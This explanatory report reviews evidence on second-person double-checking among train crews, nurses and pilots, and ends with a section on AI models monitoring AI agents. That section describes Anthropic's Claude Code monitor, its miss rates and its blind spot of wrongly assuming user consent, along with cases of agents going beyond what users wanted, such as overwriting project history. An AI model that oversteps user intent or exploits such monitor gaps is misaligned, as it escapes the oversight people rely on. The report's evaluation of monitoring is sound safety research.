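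The experiment doesn't show why the copilots added so little, because the researchers recorded only the crew's responses, not where each person looked. The copilots may have been busy with arithmetic or may have trusted the same aid as the pilots. A gauge also returned to normal after ten seconds, so a copilot who noticed an abnormal reading had to tell the pilot quickly.

Skitka also reports that telling students they must verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference to the number of errors, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction. Explaining the two kinds of error and how to avoid them lowered commission errors to 2.59, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but did not reduce omission errors. It may be easier to teach people to question a wrong message than to notice a missing one. A train crew needs to do both, since a dispatcher can enter a wrong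 speed limit or forget to enter one.

A 2001 study by Mosier and colleagues is good evidence that professional aircrews also make these errors, but not that a second pilot fails to reduce them. Researchers often cite it as finding no advantage for two-person crews. However, it appears to be the NASA simulation that ran alongside Skitka's experiment, and according to Skitka, that simulation had no comparison group of pilots flying alone.

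### Pairs who each checked less

Psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin measured how much each person checked. Their participants ran a simulated chemical plant by doing mental arithmetic to order supplies, opening and closing valves to change the coolant, and monitoring an automated system that diagnosed the state of the plant's reaction chambers. To verify a diagnosis, a participant had to click on two readings, and the software recorded every click.

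In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (2013), Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel divided 46 people into three groups. People who believed a colleague was monitoring the same automation checked it significantly less than people who worked alone, and were more likely to miss an unexpected failure. The drop in checking was smaller in a third group, who also had a colleague but expected the researchers to track each person's checking and report it back to them.

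Two people who each check less might still check more between them than one person does. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, tested this with 36 people, 35 of them students. Partners met before the session and sat next to each other, but they had a partition between them and could not talk. The researchers told them that only the team's result would count.

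Over 48 minutes, the automation made 144 diagnoses. People working alone fully checked an average of 112, while each person with a partner checked only 85. Between them, the two partners checked 125. The difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant, and Cymek and colleagues concluded that the reduced effort could cancel out the benefit of a second person.

That conclusion is a little stronger than the data support. The pairs left about 19 diagnoses unchecked, 40 percent fewer than the 32 left by a person alone. With so few participants, a real improvement of that size could easily fail to reach significance. It is clearer that the pairs checked less than they could have. If both partners had checked as much as people did alone, and had chosen what to check independently of each other, they would have covered about 137 diagnoses.

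The pairs were ahead mainly in the first eight minutes. After that, people working alone checked slightly more and people with partners slightly less.

The automation in this experiment never failed, so the results show how often people looked but not how many errors they caught. The automation did fail in the two experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018), where people with a partner found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair's combined score was no better than one person's. When people with a partner expected individual feedback after the session, they each found about as many failures as people working alone, and pairs did better than individuals. They had not yet received the feedback, so they must have checked more because they expected it.

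If partners' misses are unrelated, a 25 percent drop in the share of failures each person finds cancels the benefit of a second person only when someone alone would find about 89 percent or more. Someone who would find 60 percent alone finds 45 percent in a pair, but the two together still find about 70 percent. A drop in effort may therefore matter most in an experienced crew, where one attentive person would already notice nearly everything.

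### When people slack off and when they work harder

The drop in checking is a case of social loafing. In a group, people also clap more quietly, pull less hard on a rope and pay less attention than they do alone. Skitka cites a 1989 study by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone when watching a screen for brief flashes.

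One explanation, from the psychologists Karau and Williams, is that people work hard in a group only if they expect their effort to affect a result they care about. If a partner will almost certainly find the failure anyway, a second look seems to add little. People are more likely to loaf when nobody can tell who did what, when their partner is good at the task, and when both do the same thing. They are less likely to loaf when the task is difficult and they think their contribution is needed.

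People can instead work harder than they would alone because they expect their partner to fall short, an effect called social compensation.

In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) describes two earlier studies that show how a partner's reliability affects the second check. In 1997, Conte and Jacobs had people look for errors in a document that someone else had already checked. People spent less time on the document and missed more errors when the first checker was highly reliable, but not when the first checker was less reliable. Bertović later asked people to look for flaws in ultrasound images of a copper part. The first inspector had found only 66 percent of the flaws, but some participants were told that this inspector was highly experienced. They found as many flaws as participants who were told nothing about the inspector's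 experience, probably because they could see that their partner was missing flaws.

A conductor who works with an excellent engineer therefore has the most reason to relax. If the conductor has seen another engineer miss a restriction, they may watch that engineer closely. This is a sensible use of limited attention, but it makes the check weakest when a good engineer makes a rare mistake.

### Hiding the first person's answer

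In the chemical plant experiments described so far, partners monitored the automation at the same time. In many double checks, the second person checks after the first and may or may not see the first person's answer. Researchers call the check "blinded" if the second person does not see that answer.

Cymek and Manzey compared blinded and nonblinded checks in 2022, again with three tasks to do at once. According to Cymek, neither person reduced their effort in the blinded version. In the nonblinded version, the second person saw the ratings of a highly reliable partner, checked much less, and did not put the saved effort into their other work. Even so, pairs in both versions found more defects than people working alone.

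Cymek then tried a task closer to reading mammograms. Participants searched 320 blurred images for the letter E while ignoring the letter F. They uncovered each image a little at a time by moving a small window over it. One image in ten contained a target. A colored frame warned participants when they were taking too long.

In the blinded experiment of 60 people, nobody reduced their effort because they had a partner. People working alone found 40 percent of the targets, and pairs found 71 percent. Pairs also raised more false alarms, about 3 per 320 images, compared with 1.6 for people working alone. False alarms had little consequence in this task, but on a railroad one could stop a train for no reason.

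In the nonblinded experiment, with 57 people, each second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from a partner. The researchers had scripted the marks to be correct for the first three-quarters of the session. In the last quarter the marks stopped, as if a reliable colleague had become tired, and nine targets went unmarked. The second inspectors found an average of 34 percent of those nine targets, or about three, compared with 36 percent for people working alone.

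This is close to a direct measurement of a catch rate, and the result is fairly reassuring about loafing. After a long run of correct marks, the second inspectors did not do significantly worse than people working alone. They averaged 7.0 seconds per image, which was less than the first inspectors' 8.9 seconds but not significantly less than the 7.6 seconds of people working alone. The catch rate was low mainly because the task was hard.

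Cymek suggests that loafing was worse in the 2022 experiment because people had several things to do at once. If so, a conductor would be most likely to rely on the engineer while copying down a dispatcher's order.

An experiment on railroad control also supports keeping the two checks separate. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs for 32 minutes to identify trains on the wrong route. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. Both kinds of pair did better when they only had to match two pieces of information than when they had to analyze a situation. The study compared two ways of working in pairs, so it does not show how much better either is than one person.

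Crew members would find it difficult to hide their answers from each other in a cab, where they are supposed to call signals aloud. Even hospitals, which can separate the two checks more easily, rarely do so. About 1 percent of nurses' double checks are fully independent, according to the review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*. A railroad could still ask the conductor to work out a speed limit from the paperwork before looking at the engineer's screen. This kind of procedure would be harder to use for a signal that appears for only a few seconds.

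### Checking less and missing the same things

Two people can be a poor check because each looks less carefully, or because both look carefully and still miss the same things. The Berlin experiments are strong evidence that people sometimes look less carefully, but they show almost no sign that partners tended to miss the same items.

Testing for shared misses requires comparing the pair's result with the result expected if the two partners missed things independently, each at the rate they had while working together. Rates from people working alone are unsuitable for this comparison because having a partner may change how often a person misses something.

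| Experiment and measure | Person alone | Each person in a pair | Pair, if misses were unrelated | Pair, actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cymek and colleagues: diagnoses fully checked | 78% | 59% | 83% | 87% |
| Cymek, blinded: targets found | 40% | 50% and 46% | 73% | 71% |
| Cymek, nonblinded: targets found in the last quarter | 36% | 44% and 34% | 63% | 67% |

In the chemical plant experiment, having a partner lowered each person's checking rate from 78 to 59 percent. But the pair together covered slightly more than two people checking independently at 59 percent would have, so partners did not tend to skip the same diagnoses.

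In the blinded image search, the second inspector found about 42 percent of the targets that the first had missed, compared with 46 percent of targets overall. The two figures would be equal if the checks were independent, so these checks were close to independent. Cymek points out that pairs found more than the roughly 64 percent of targets expected from two independent people working at the solo rate. This was because each person in a pair found somewhat more targets than people working alone, although that difference was not significant.

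These pairs had little opportunity to make the same mistakes. In the image experiments, the partners' computers were not connected and the researchers combined their scores afterwards, so neither partner could persuade the other that an E was an F. Everyone could also see the images equally well, and nothing like fog or a misleading signal made a few of them much harder than the rest.

Skitka's experiment gave more opportunity for shared errors because both students saw the same wrong message from the same aid. But only the crew's final response is available, so we can't tell whether the copilots had stopped looking or had looked and been misled.

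The difference matters when a railroad chooses a remedy. Individual feedback could make a conductor look at the display more often, but that won't help if the display is wrong.

### Experiments in the locomotive cab simulator

As of early December 2026, no published train-simulator experiment appears to have compared one person in the cab with two. The Federal Railroad Administration could run such an experiment on its full-size locomotive simulator in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The agency's list of the simulator's publications, *Reports & Presentations*, runs to 2024 and includes studies of displays, fatigue and alerts, but no title mentions crew size. From 2022 to 2024, the agency used the simulator to test devices that monitor the engineer's condition.

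The closest study, the Federal Railroad Administration's *Human Error Analyses Associated with Locomotive Cab Automation* (2022), describes ten sessions in which three professional engineers drove 17 miles of simulated track. The researchers saw three kinds of error. One engineer overlooked a request for information from the energy management system and then did not notice that it had switched to manual control. The other two errors were a failure to stop at a road crossing where the train had to stop and a case of exceeding the speed limit by about 40 percent. PTC was not in use during any of these errors.

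The sessions involved three engineers and lacked strict experimental controls, so they show that such errors can happen but not how often. The researchers did not measure how much a conductor would have helped. They called for studies of how much a conductor helps by noticing a potential error and warning the engineer.

Sebok (2020), in *Human Error Potential in Human Automation Interaction*, recommended giving the conductor copies of the PTC and energy management displays, so that the conductor could notice when the automation changed mode. This would let the conductor catch the error, but the Berlin experiments suggest that it may not be enough, because a conductor who believes the engineer is watching the displays may seldom look at the copies.

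The Federal Railroad Administration planned a larger experiment with 24 two-person crews. According to its *Experimental Investigation of Automation-induced Human Error in the Locomotive Cab*, the crews would drive with and without automation, under light and heavy workloads. In the heavy-workload runs, a dispatcher would call just before the automation changed mode. The researchers chose this distraction because a radio call had coincided with the missed request in the earlier sessions.

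Both crew members would hear the call, so it could make both of them miss the change. The experiment could show how often that happens, but not how much the conductor helps, because the plan had no engineers working alone. Federal approval for the study ran until February 2022, according to OMB.report, a website that collects government paperwork. The results were due to appear in a technical report, but the simulator's publication list has no report under that name.

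A better comparison comes from aviation, where NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration tested 36 airline pilots in a Boeing 737 simulator. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the pilots formed 18 crews, each from a single airline, and flew both routine and abnormal flights. Both pilots were on duty in some flights, one was resting in others, and in the rest one pilot was alone in the cockpit.

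ALPA's *Two Pilots Always on the Flight Deck* describes an experiment in which pilots' workload rose significantly when they flew alone with a fault, such as a hydraulic leak or the failure of both generators, and errors rose with workload. ALPA is a pilots' union that opposes smaller crews, so it has an interest in the result. The experiment is good evidence that a second professional helps in an emergency, but the second pilot may have reduced errors by taking over some of the work rather than by catching the first pilot's mistakes.

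### From students to certified crews

Some differences between train crews and the students should make the second person on a train a better check. A conductor can lose their certificate for breaking the rules, while the students faced no penalty for missing a letter E. The conductor also has duties that the engineer does not share, and people are less likely to loaf when their contribution is distinct.

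However, being accountable for an accident is different from expecting someone to score every check. The students in Cymek's 2018 experiments worked harder because they expected feedback on their own monitoring. If a conductor fails to look at a signal that the engineer has read correctly, usually nobody finds out. Railroads could provide something closer to the feedback those students expected by reviewing PTC warnings with both crew members, or by testing conductors in a simulator and giving them their results.

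The remedy may also be less effective for professionals. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline pilots in simulated flights in the 1990s and found that making them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so this doesn't show that a railroad could make people as careful by announcing that it will hold them responsible.

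The laboratory sessions were also short. None of the Berlin experiments described here kept people at the main task for much more than an hour, whereas the Clarkston crew had been on duty for more than ten hours. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, Cymek discusses an experiment in which people inspected circuit boards after a robot. Cymek says that the loss of motivation tends to be much greater in long, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback, and calls for tests with skilled workers in real workplaces. People in a laboratory also know they are being watched, which probably makes them more careful.

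Errors are also much rarer on a railroad than in these experiments. Skitka's aid was wrong or silent 12 times in a session, and a tenth of Cymek's images contained a target. People tend to miss a larger share of things that seldom appear, which is why airports insert fake threats into the X-ray images their screeners see. If an engineer almost never misreads a signal, the conductor gets little practice at catching such mistakes and would catch a smaller share of them even when trying hard.

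The Berlin researchers also kept partners from talking. The partners therefore could not mislead each other, but they also could not wake each other up or ask whether a reading looked odd, both of which conductors do.

The students shared few causes of error, so the experiments are least informative about the effects of shared causes. A train crew will probably have more errors in common than the students did, even if its members are better trained and try harder.

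## Field studies of double-checking by nurses and pilots

Nurses and airline pilots check each other's work every day, and researchers have watched them do it. Both jobs pair people qualified for the same task, so they fit the idea of a second qualified person more closely than most US train crews do. The observers also recorded harmless errors, which accident reports leave out. They found that people often did the second check in a way that made it much weaker than the rules intended.

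### Required checks on a children's ward

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before one of them gives it to a patient. In an independent check, each nurse checks the order, the drug and the dose without telling the other what to expect. In a primed check, one nurse first tells the other part of the answer, such as the drug's name, so the second nurse may see what they expect to see.

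In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026) describes a study her team carried out at a children's hospital in Sydney. In 2016, trained observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. Another researcher, who did not know which doses two nurses had checked, compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts to find errors. The error count therefore did not depend on nurses noticing or admitting their own mistakes.

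Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses.

| What the nurses did | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent double check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed double check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

The policy explained the independent check step by step and included a flow chart. Nurses almost always called a colleague over, as instructed, but almost never kept the two checks separate.

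Errors were about as common with a double check (72 per 100 doses) as without one (71 per 100). These figures include departures from hospital policy as well as wrong drugs and doses. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, nurses and working conditions, the odds of an error were 11 percent lower with a double check, but the plausible range ran from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher. A modest benefit is possible, but the study would probably have detected a halving of errors. Nurses may have skipped the check mainly when a dose was simple, which would make checking look less useful than it is. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to test the procedure the hospital had asked for.

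The result was better when nurses could choose whether to double-check. Another 1,577 doses did not require a second check, but nurses asked for one in 416 cases. There were 29 errors per 100 doses with the optional check and 37 without it, and the adjusted odds of an error were 29 percent lower with the check. Most of the difference was in wrong-dose errors.

A nurse who asks for help may have a particular doubt, which gives both people something to look for. Nurses with less than two years' experience asked more often, which fits this explanation. But nurses also asked more often when they were not multitasking, and an unhurried nurse may make fewer errors even without a check. The researchers adjusted for this, but a nurse who chooses to double-check may also be more careful in ways that nobody recorded.

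Independent checks are hard to fit into a working day. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medicine rooms and the lack of a free colleague among the reasons nurses don't follow the procedure. Junior nurses may also hesitate to question a senior colleague's work. Hospitals often measure compliance by whether a second nurse signed the record, but a signature doesn't show whether that nurse checked the medicine independently.

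### Testing independent checks

Earlier research did little to settle whether double-checking works. Koyama, Maddox, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies but rated only three as good. Of those three, one linked double-checking with fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often nurses did the checks. None of the 13 examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

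Westbrook, McMullan, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking*. In their trial, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs through two-hour simulations. Each pair prepared some medicines with a single check and others with an independent double check. The researchers had planted errors, so they knew how many there were to find.

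The third column of the table, calculated from the trial's results, gives the share of errors a pair would find if each nurse checked as well as a nurse working alone and their misses were unrelated.

| Nurses | One nurse alone | Pair, if misses were unrelated | Pair, actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66% | 89% | 78% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73% | 93% | 67% |
| More experienced | 63% | 86% | 83% |

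Overall, adding a second nurse helped about half as much as an independent second check would have. Experienced nurses came close to the figure calculated for independent checks. Less experienced nurses did no better with a second nurse, and the small drop from 73 to 67 percent could easily be due to chance.

Social loafing probably explains much of the difference. Less experienced nurses found 26 percent more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers, so a nurse who found 73 percent alone would have found only about 58 percent as a first checker. The second nurse had to add 15 percentage points for the pair to match one nurse checking alone, but on average added only about nine.

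In the Berlin experiments, people with partners also checked less, but the participants were mostly students. This trial found the same effect in qualified nurses doing a familiar task. It also suggests that independence alone is not enough, because some of these nurses still relied on each other even though they kept their answers separate.

Westbrook writes that nurses in this trial were 10 percent less likely to detect errors when working in pairs. That figure appears to describe each nurse's own performance, since the pairs as a whole found more errors than single nurses. Westbrook's stronger argument for ending mandatory checks is the time they take. In the trial, the independent check added about five minutes for each set of medicines, and nurses said they could not do it on a busy ward.

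Some hospitals have dropped the requirement. Westbrook cites a 2024 study by Konwinski and colleagues of a US children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk medicines. Over 40 months and 4,417 patients, the researchers found no increase in errors, length of stay or deaths in hospital. This is reassuring, but few deaths in intensive care result from a medicine error that a second nurse would have caught, so a small increase in such deaths might not be detectable in the overall death rate.

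Double-checking is harder in an emergency. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* (2019) describes 29 errors that nurses could have caught at the double check, before the medicine reached the simulated patient, but they caught none. In 14 cases, the two nurses checked the step containing the error together and missed it, so checking more of the steps would not have been enough.

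A second nurse can also talk the first out of a correct suspicion. In an earlier simulation by Douglass and colleagues, 7 of 21 pairs who double-checked found planted errors, compared with 2 of 22 in the single-check group. But in some pairs, the first nurse raised a concern and the second wrongly reassured the first. Those pairs did worse than a single nurse who acted on the doubt would have.

### What an observer saw in airline cockpits

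The captain and first officer of an airliner can both fly it. On each flight, one is the flying pilot, who controls the aircraft directly or through the autopilot. The other is the monitoring pilot, who reads out checklists and tracks the aircraft's position, its systems and the flying pilot's actions. They commonly swap roles between flights, but the captain remains in command.

Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, studied 60 ordinary flights at three airlines. Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the cockpit's spare seat and noted every deviation from the airline's written procedures, however minor. He counted 899, about 15 per flight.

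| Type of deviation | Number | Corrected by anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Using checklists | 194 | 14% |
| Monitoring | 391 | 6% |
| Flying and operating the aircraft | 314 | 35% |
| All | 899 | 18% |

The other pilot made 63 percent of the corrections, and so corrected only about 11 percent of all the deviations. The pilot who had made the deviation made some of the remaining corrections, and air traffic controllers and others made about as many.

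Berman counted lapses as small as a checklist response in the wrong words, and most deviations had no visible effect except to weaken a safeguard, so the 89 percent figure does not mean that pilots miss that share of each other's serious errors. Berman also could not tell whether a pilot had missed a deviation or had seen it and let it pass. The 35 percent figure for flying and operating the aircraft is a better guide to how often someone corrects the sort of error an engineer might make. Dismukes and Berman cite two other studies with higher figures, 36 percent on airline flights and 63 percent in a simulator. Part of the difference probably comes from how the researchers defined an error.

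Crews were much better at correcting mistakes that had visible results. They corrected 14 of 18 errors with the autopilot control panel, but only 1 of 113 failures to verify something. A skipped check usually leaves nothing to see, unlike a wrong setting, which stays on display. An engineer who has stopped supervising the automation also usually leaves no visible sign of it.

Some of the uncorrected deviations were serious. Airlines require an aircraft on approach to be "stabilized" by a certain height, meaning that it is at the right speed, on the right path and set up for landing. Otherwise, the crew must climb away and try again. On nine of the 60 flights the aircraft was not stabilized at that height, but eight of the nine crews continued to land. All eight aircraft became stable before touchdown, one of them only 200 feet above the ground. Both pilots could see the instruments, so it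 is unlikely that all eight crews failed to notice.

The study had only one observer, so nobody could test whether another observer would have counted the same deviations. The crews also knew Berman was watching, which probably made them more careful than usual.

### Why pilots missed errors or did not challenge them

Pilots sometimes look at a switch without seeing that it is in the wrong position. They have found it correctly set hundreds of times, and may have set it themselves a minute earlier, so they glance at it and see what they expect. They also have to monitor while talking on the radio or entering data. Because a missed check rarely causes trouble, pilots can become careless about checking without realizing it.

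In simulator studies that Dismukes and Berman cite, pilots who had not spoken up about an error most often said that they had noticed it but thought it too minor to mention. The next most common reason was that they had not noticed it. A pilot who objects to every small lapse can make the cockpit tense, and a captain who does so can discourage a first officer from speaking. But pilots often find it hard to tell at the time which small lapse will matter.

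Rank made a large difference. Captains corrected 27.9 percent of the deviations that first officers made while flying, but first officers pointed out only 12.1 percent of those that captains made while flying. First officers may have noticed less, but the simulator studies suggest they were also less willing to object. They tended to hint where a captain would give an order, and they spoke up less when the correction would embarrass the captain.

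Familiarity may also help. Crews flying together for the first time averaged 22 deviations, compared with 14 for other crews, but there were only eight such flights and the difference was of borderline statistical significance. Pairing strangers with different habits may reduce the mistakes they share, but they may also coordinate less well and make more mistakes in the first place.

### Giving the second pilot a different task

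Airlines script the checks to try to keep the second pilot from only watching. On a typical checklist, the monitoring pilot reads an item aloud, the flying pilot checks it and gives a set response, and the monitoring pilot then checks it too. For the landing gear, the response is "down, three green", which refers to three lights that show the wheels are locked. At some airlines, one pilot points to a newly entered altitude while the other reads it out, so both have to look at it.

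Crews also use two methods to set up the aircraft. A pilot first works through the controls in a memorized order, then the crew runs a shorter checklist of the most important items, which can catch something the pilot forgot. In 48 cases, however, pilots skipped the first step and used the checklist as a list of things to do. The controls may still have been set correctly, but the crew had checked them only once.

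The altitude callout, another scripted check, shows how a person can come to depend on the machine they are meant to back up. The monitoring pilot is supposed to call out when the aircraft is 1,000 feet from its assigned altitude, just before an automatic chime sounds. Pilots made this call late or omitted it about a third of the time, often because they waited for the chime. If someone has set the automation wrongly, the chime may not sound, and a pilot who relies on it will not make the call either. Similarly, a conductor who waits for a positive train control alarm before reminding the engineer of a restriction would give no reminder if the alarm did not sound.

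Dismukes and Berman recommend more specific scripts. On an unstable approach, for example, the monitoring pilot could say that the aircraft is 20 knots too fast. A busy colleague then knows what to fix, and a first officer may find it easier to state a number than to criticize the captain. They also suggest that instructors secretly ask one pilot to make a mistake during simulator training, to see whether the other catches it. This would give pilots feedback on their monitoring, which they seldom get on real flights.

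### The European study of one pilot in cruise

Aircraft makers have proposed letting one pilot sleep during the cruise, the long middle part of a flight, while the other flies alone. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, commissioned research on whether this could be as safe as having two pilots on duty. It also asked about having only one pilot for the whole flight, a more distant possibility.

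Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate equal safety for the cruise proposal. Their main concerns were detecting the lone pilot's incapacitation, replacing the second pilot's cross-checks, and managing the grogginess of a pilot who has just woken up, which can last up to 35 minutes. According to AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025), EASA needs more research and new cockpit technology before it can recommend going further.

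The evidence on cross-checking is thin. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) reports experiments on pilots' workload, awareness and decisions when they flew alone. In one simulated medical emergency, a pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion. The crew corrected the mistake only after the resting pilot returned and the two worked through the decision together. This is a clear example of a second person catching an error, but one case can't establish how often that happens. Nearly all the participants said they worried about losing cross-checking.

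The conclusion also depends on who bears the burden of proof. EASA starts from two pilots, so anyone who wants to remove one must show that the substitute is as good. Rutten and colleagues therefore did not have to measure how many errors a second pilot catches to find that no system yet does the same job. The US rule on train crews puts a similar burden on large railroads.

The case for a second person is stronger when the concern is incapacitation. In a 1971 simulation that Rutten and colleagues cite, it took an average of 90 seconds, and up to four minutes, for anyone to detect that a pilot was subtly incapacitated. That average is not much faster than the roughly two minutes a US locomotive's alerter allows at low speed. But a colleague can also notice sweating, closing eyes or odd decisions in someone who is still moving the controls. Rutten and colleagues suggest that a lone pilot might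 need something like the vigilance devices on trains, because a pilot in cruise may have no reason to touch anything for a long time.

### How far the results apply to a train cab

A nurse can stop and reread the medicine label and the chart. A conductor can do the same with paperwork before departure, but can't stop to recheck a signal as the train approaches it. Once the Burlington train had passed the third signal, only ten seconds remained before the crossover. A conductor has to speak early enough for the train to slow down, which leaves little time for two separate checks and a comparison.

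Railroads' callout rules also resemble the hospital's primed checks, because one person hears the other name the signal before naming it themselves. The Sydney study suggests that nearly everyone can follow such a routine without it reducing errors much, although the study does not prove that this has happened on railroads.

The second pilot has a full set of controls and can take over the flying, whereas a conductor in the cab usually has only an emergency brake valve. For the worst errors this may be enough, since stopping the train prevents most collisions and takes no driving skill. An aircraft in flight has no equally simple emergency action. But the emergency brake is poorly suited to correcting small errors. A conductor who thinks the engineer is going slightly too fast can speak up or stop the train, but cannot ease off the throttle. If the engineer disagrees, the conductor may wait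 too long before taking such a drastic step.

Conductors are in charge of the train, which should help them check the engineer. A conductor watching an engineer has the same formal position as a captain watching a first officer, and captains in that position corrected more than twice the share of the other pilot's deviations that first officers did. However, captains are expert pilots, whereas many conductors have never driven a train. A new conductor may therefore behave more like a first officer, despite being in charge.

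Some captains deal with this at the start of a flight by telling the first officer that they expect to make mistakes and want to hear about them. An engineer could say the same to a new conductor before the train leaves. This would be easy and might make the conductor quicker to speak up, but it would not help if both of them had misread a signal.

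## Tests of a second AI model as monitor

An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks by doing things like editing files or running commands. Like an engineer, it can misread an instruction or do something dangerous by mistake. A second AI model can check the agent's actions to catch these errors. Researchers can study this check more easily than the one in a locomotive cab, because they can give two models the same thousands of questions and count how often both are wrong.

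### How one model checks another

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for Claude Code, a programming agent. Actions that only read files, or that edit code inside the user's own project, run unchecked because they do little harm or are easy to reverse. Most other actions go to a second model, which gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it would block an action, it considers the action again, reasoning step by step. If the monitor allows the action, it runs; otherwise, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the system asks a person to step in.

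Other monitors read an agent's work afterwards. OpenAI ran one for five months on tens of millions of its own coding sessions, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system, and no real conversation set off the most severe alert. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported. That is encouraging, but any case that both the employees and the monitor missed would not appear in these results.

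Anthropic's monitor is a Claude model, so it resembles a conductor who trained at the same railroad as the engineer. The two models have probably learned from much of the same text, and the same company has corrected their behavior. A monitor from another developer is more like a colleague from a different railroad, but developers all train their models on large parts of the public internet. Like the conductor, the monitor can stop an action but can't do the work itself.

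Anthropic tested the monitor on 10,000 ordinary actions and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone dangerously beyond what its user wanted. The monitor blocked 0.4 percent of the ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of the dangerous ones. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. A person had refused or later flagged each of the 52 actions, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

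In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the project's history. The agent and the monitor have both interpreted the request too broadly. This looks like a shared error, although a vague request could also mislead an independent checker.

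### How often models make the same mistakes

Two accurate models will agree most of the time simply because both are usually right. A useful measure of shared errors has to allow for this. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed one called CAPA, for multiple-choice questions:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

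Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would choose the same answer. Suppose two models each get 80 percent of four-option questions right. If they were unrelated, they would both be right 64 percent of the time and choose the same wrong answer about 1.3 percent of the time, so chance agreement is about 65 percent. If they actually agree 75 percent of the time, their CAPA is about 0.28. A CAPA of 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 means they always agree.

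CAPA improves on an earlier measure by treating two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability that each model gives to every option instead of only its top choice. Two models that are 51 and 49 percent sure of the same answer therefore count as similar, even if their top choices differ.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar errors. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty did not seem to explain much of the trend.

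*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one set of questions, called Helm, pairs of models from a group of 71 did so 60 percent of the time on average. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, the rate would have been 33 percent. On a larger set with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

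Sharing a developer raised models' agreement on wrong answers less than one might expect, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on the larger set. Sharing an architecture (the basic design of the model) added about 8 points on the larger set. On Helm, accuracy mattered more. According to the regression, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average would give the same wrong answer to about 74 percent of the questions they both missed, even if they came from different companies.

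Models from different companies can also be very similar. One Google model and one from Writer, a smaller company, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were directly related.

Some of this agreement may have nothing to do with how the models were trained. Question writers often include one tempting wrong answer, and people would choose it more than a third of the time too. How the monitor works also matters. If it solves the problem itself and compares answers, it will still raise an alarm when both models are wrong but give different answers. If it only decides whether to allow an action, any error it misses gets through.

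### Newer models and panels of judges

Models can also make similar errors when they give probabilities. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. These models are no longer current, and the figure exaggerates how much a second model would miss, because two independent forecasters who each give a coin toss a 50 percent chance of landing heads will be off by the same amount. But chance cannot explain all of the models' errors, since a crowd of human forecasters was considerably more accurate.

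Much newer models also share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 test pairs. Each model was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and pairs of models were wrong together 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. By the formula for joint misses, a second model of this kind would catch about 40 percent of the first one's errors, compared with about 92 percent if their errors were unrelated.

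In this study, the errors of six leading models were no less correlated between models from different companies (0.42) than between Google's own (0.40). Small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, shared far fewer errors with the leading ones (an average correlation of 0.07), but they were also much less accurate. The table uses the study's averages to estimate how much each kind of checker would help a leading model that is right 89 percent of the time.

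| Second checker | Accuracy | Errors caught | Correct choices wrongly disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate and independent | 89% | 89% | 11% |
| Leading model from another developer | 89% | 52% | 6% |
| Small open-weight model | 66% | 57% | 33% |

The small model would catch slightly more errors but would also dispute a third of the correct choices. Someone would have to settle those disputes, and might soon stop taking them seriously. A low correlation is therefore a poor reason to choose a monitor if it comes from the monitor being wrong about other things.

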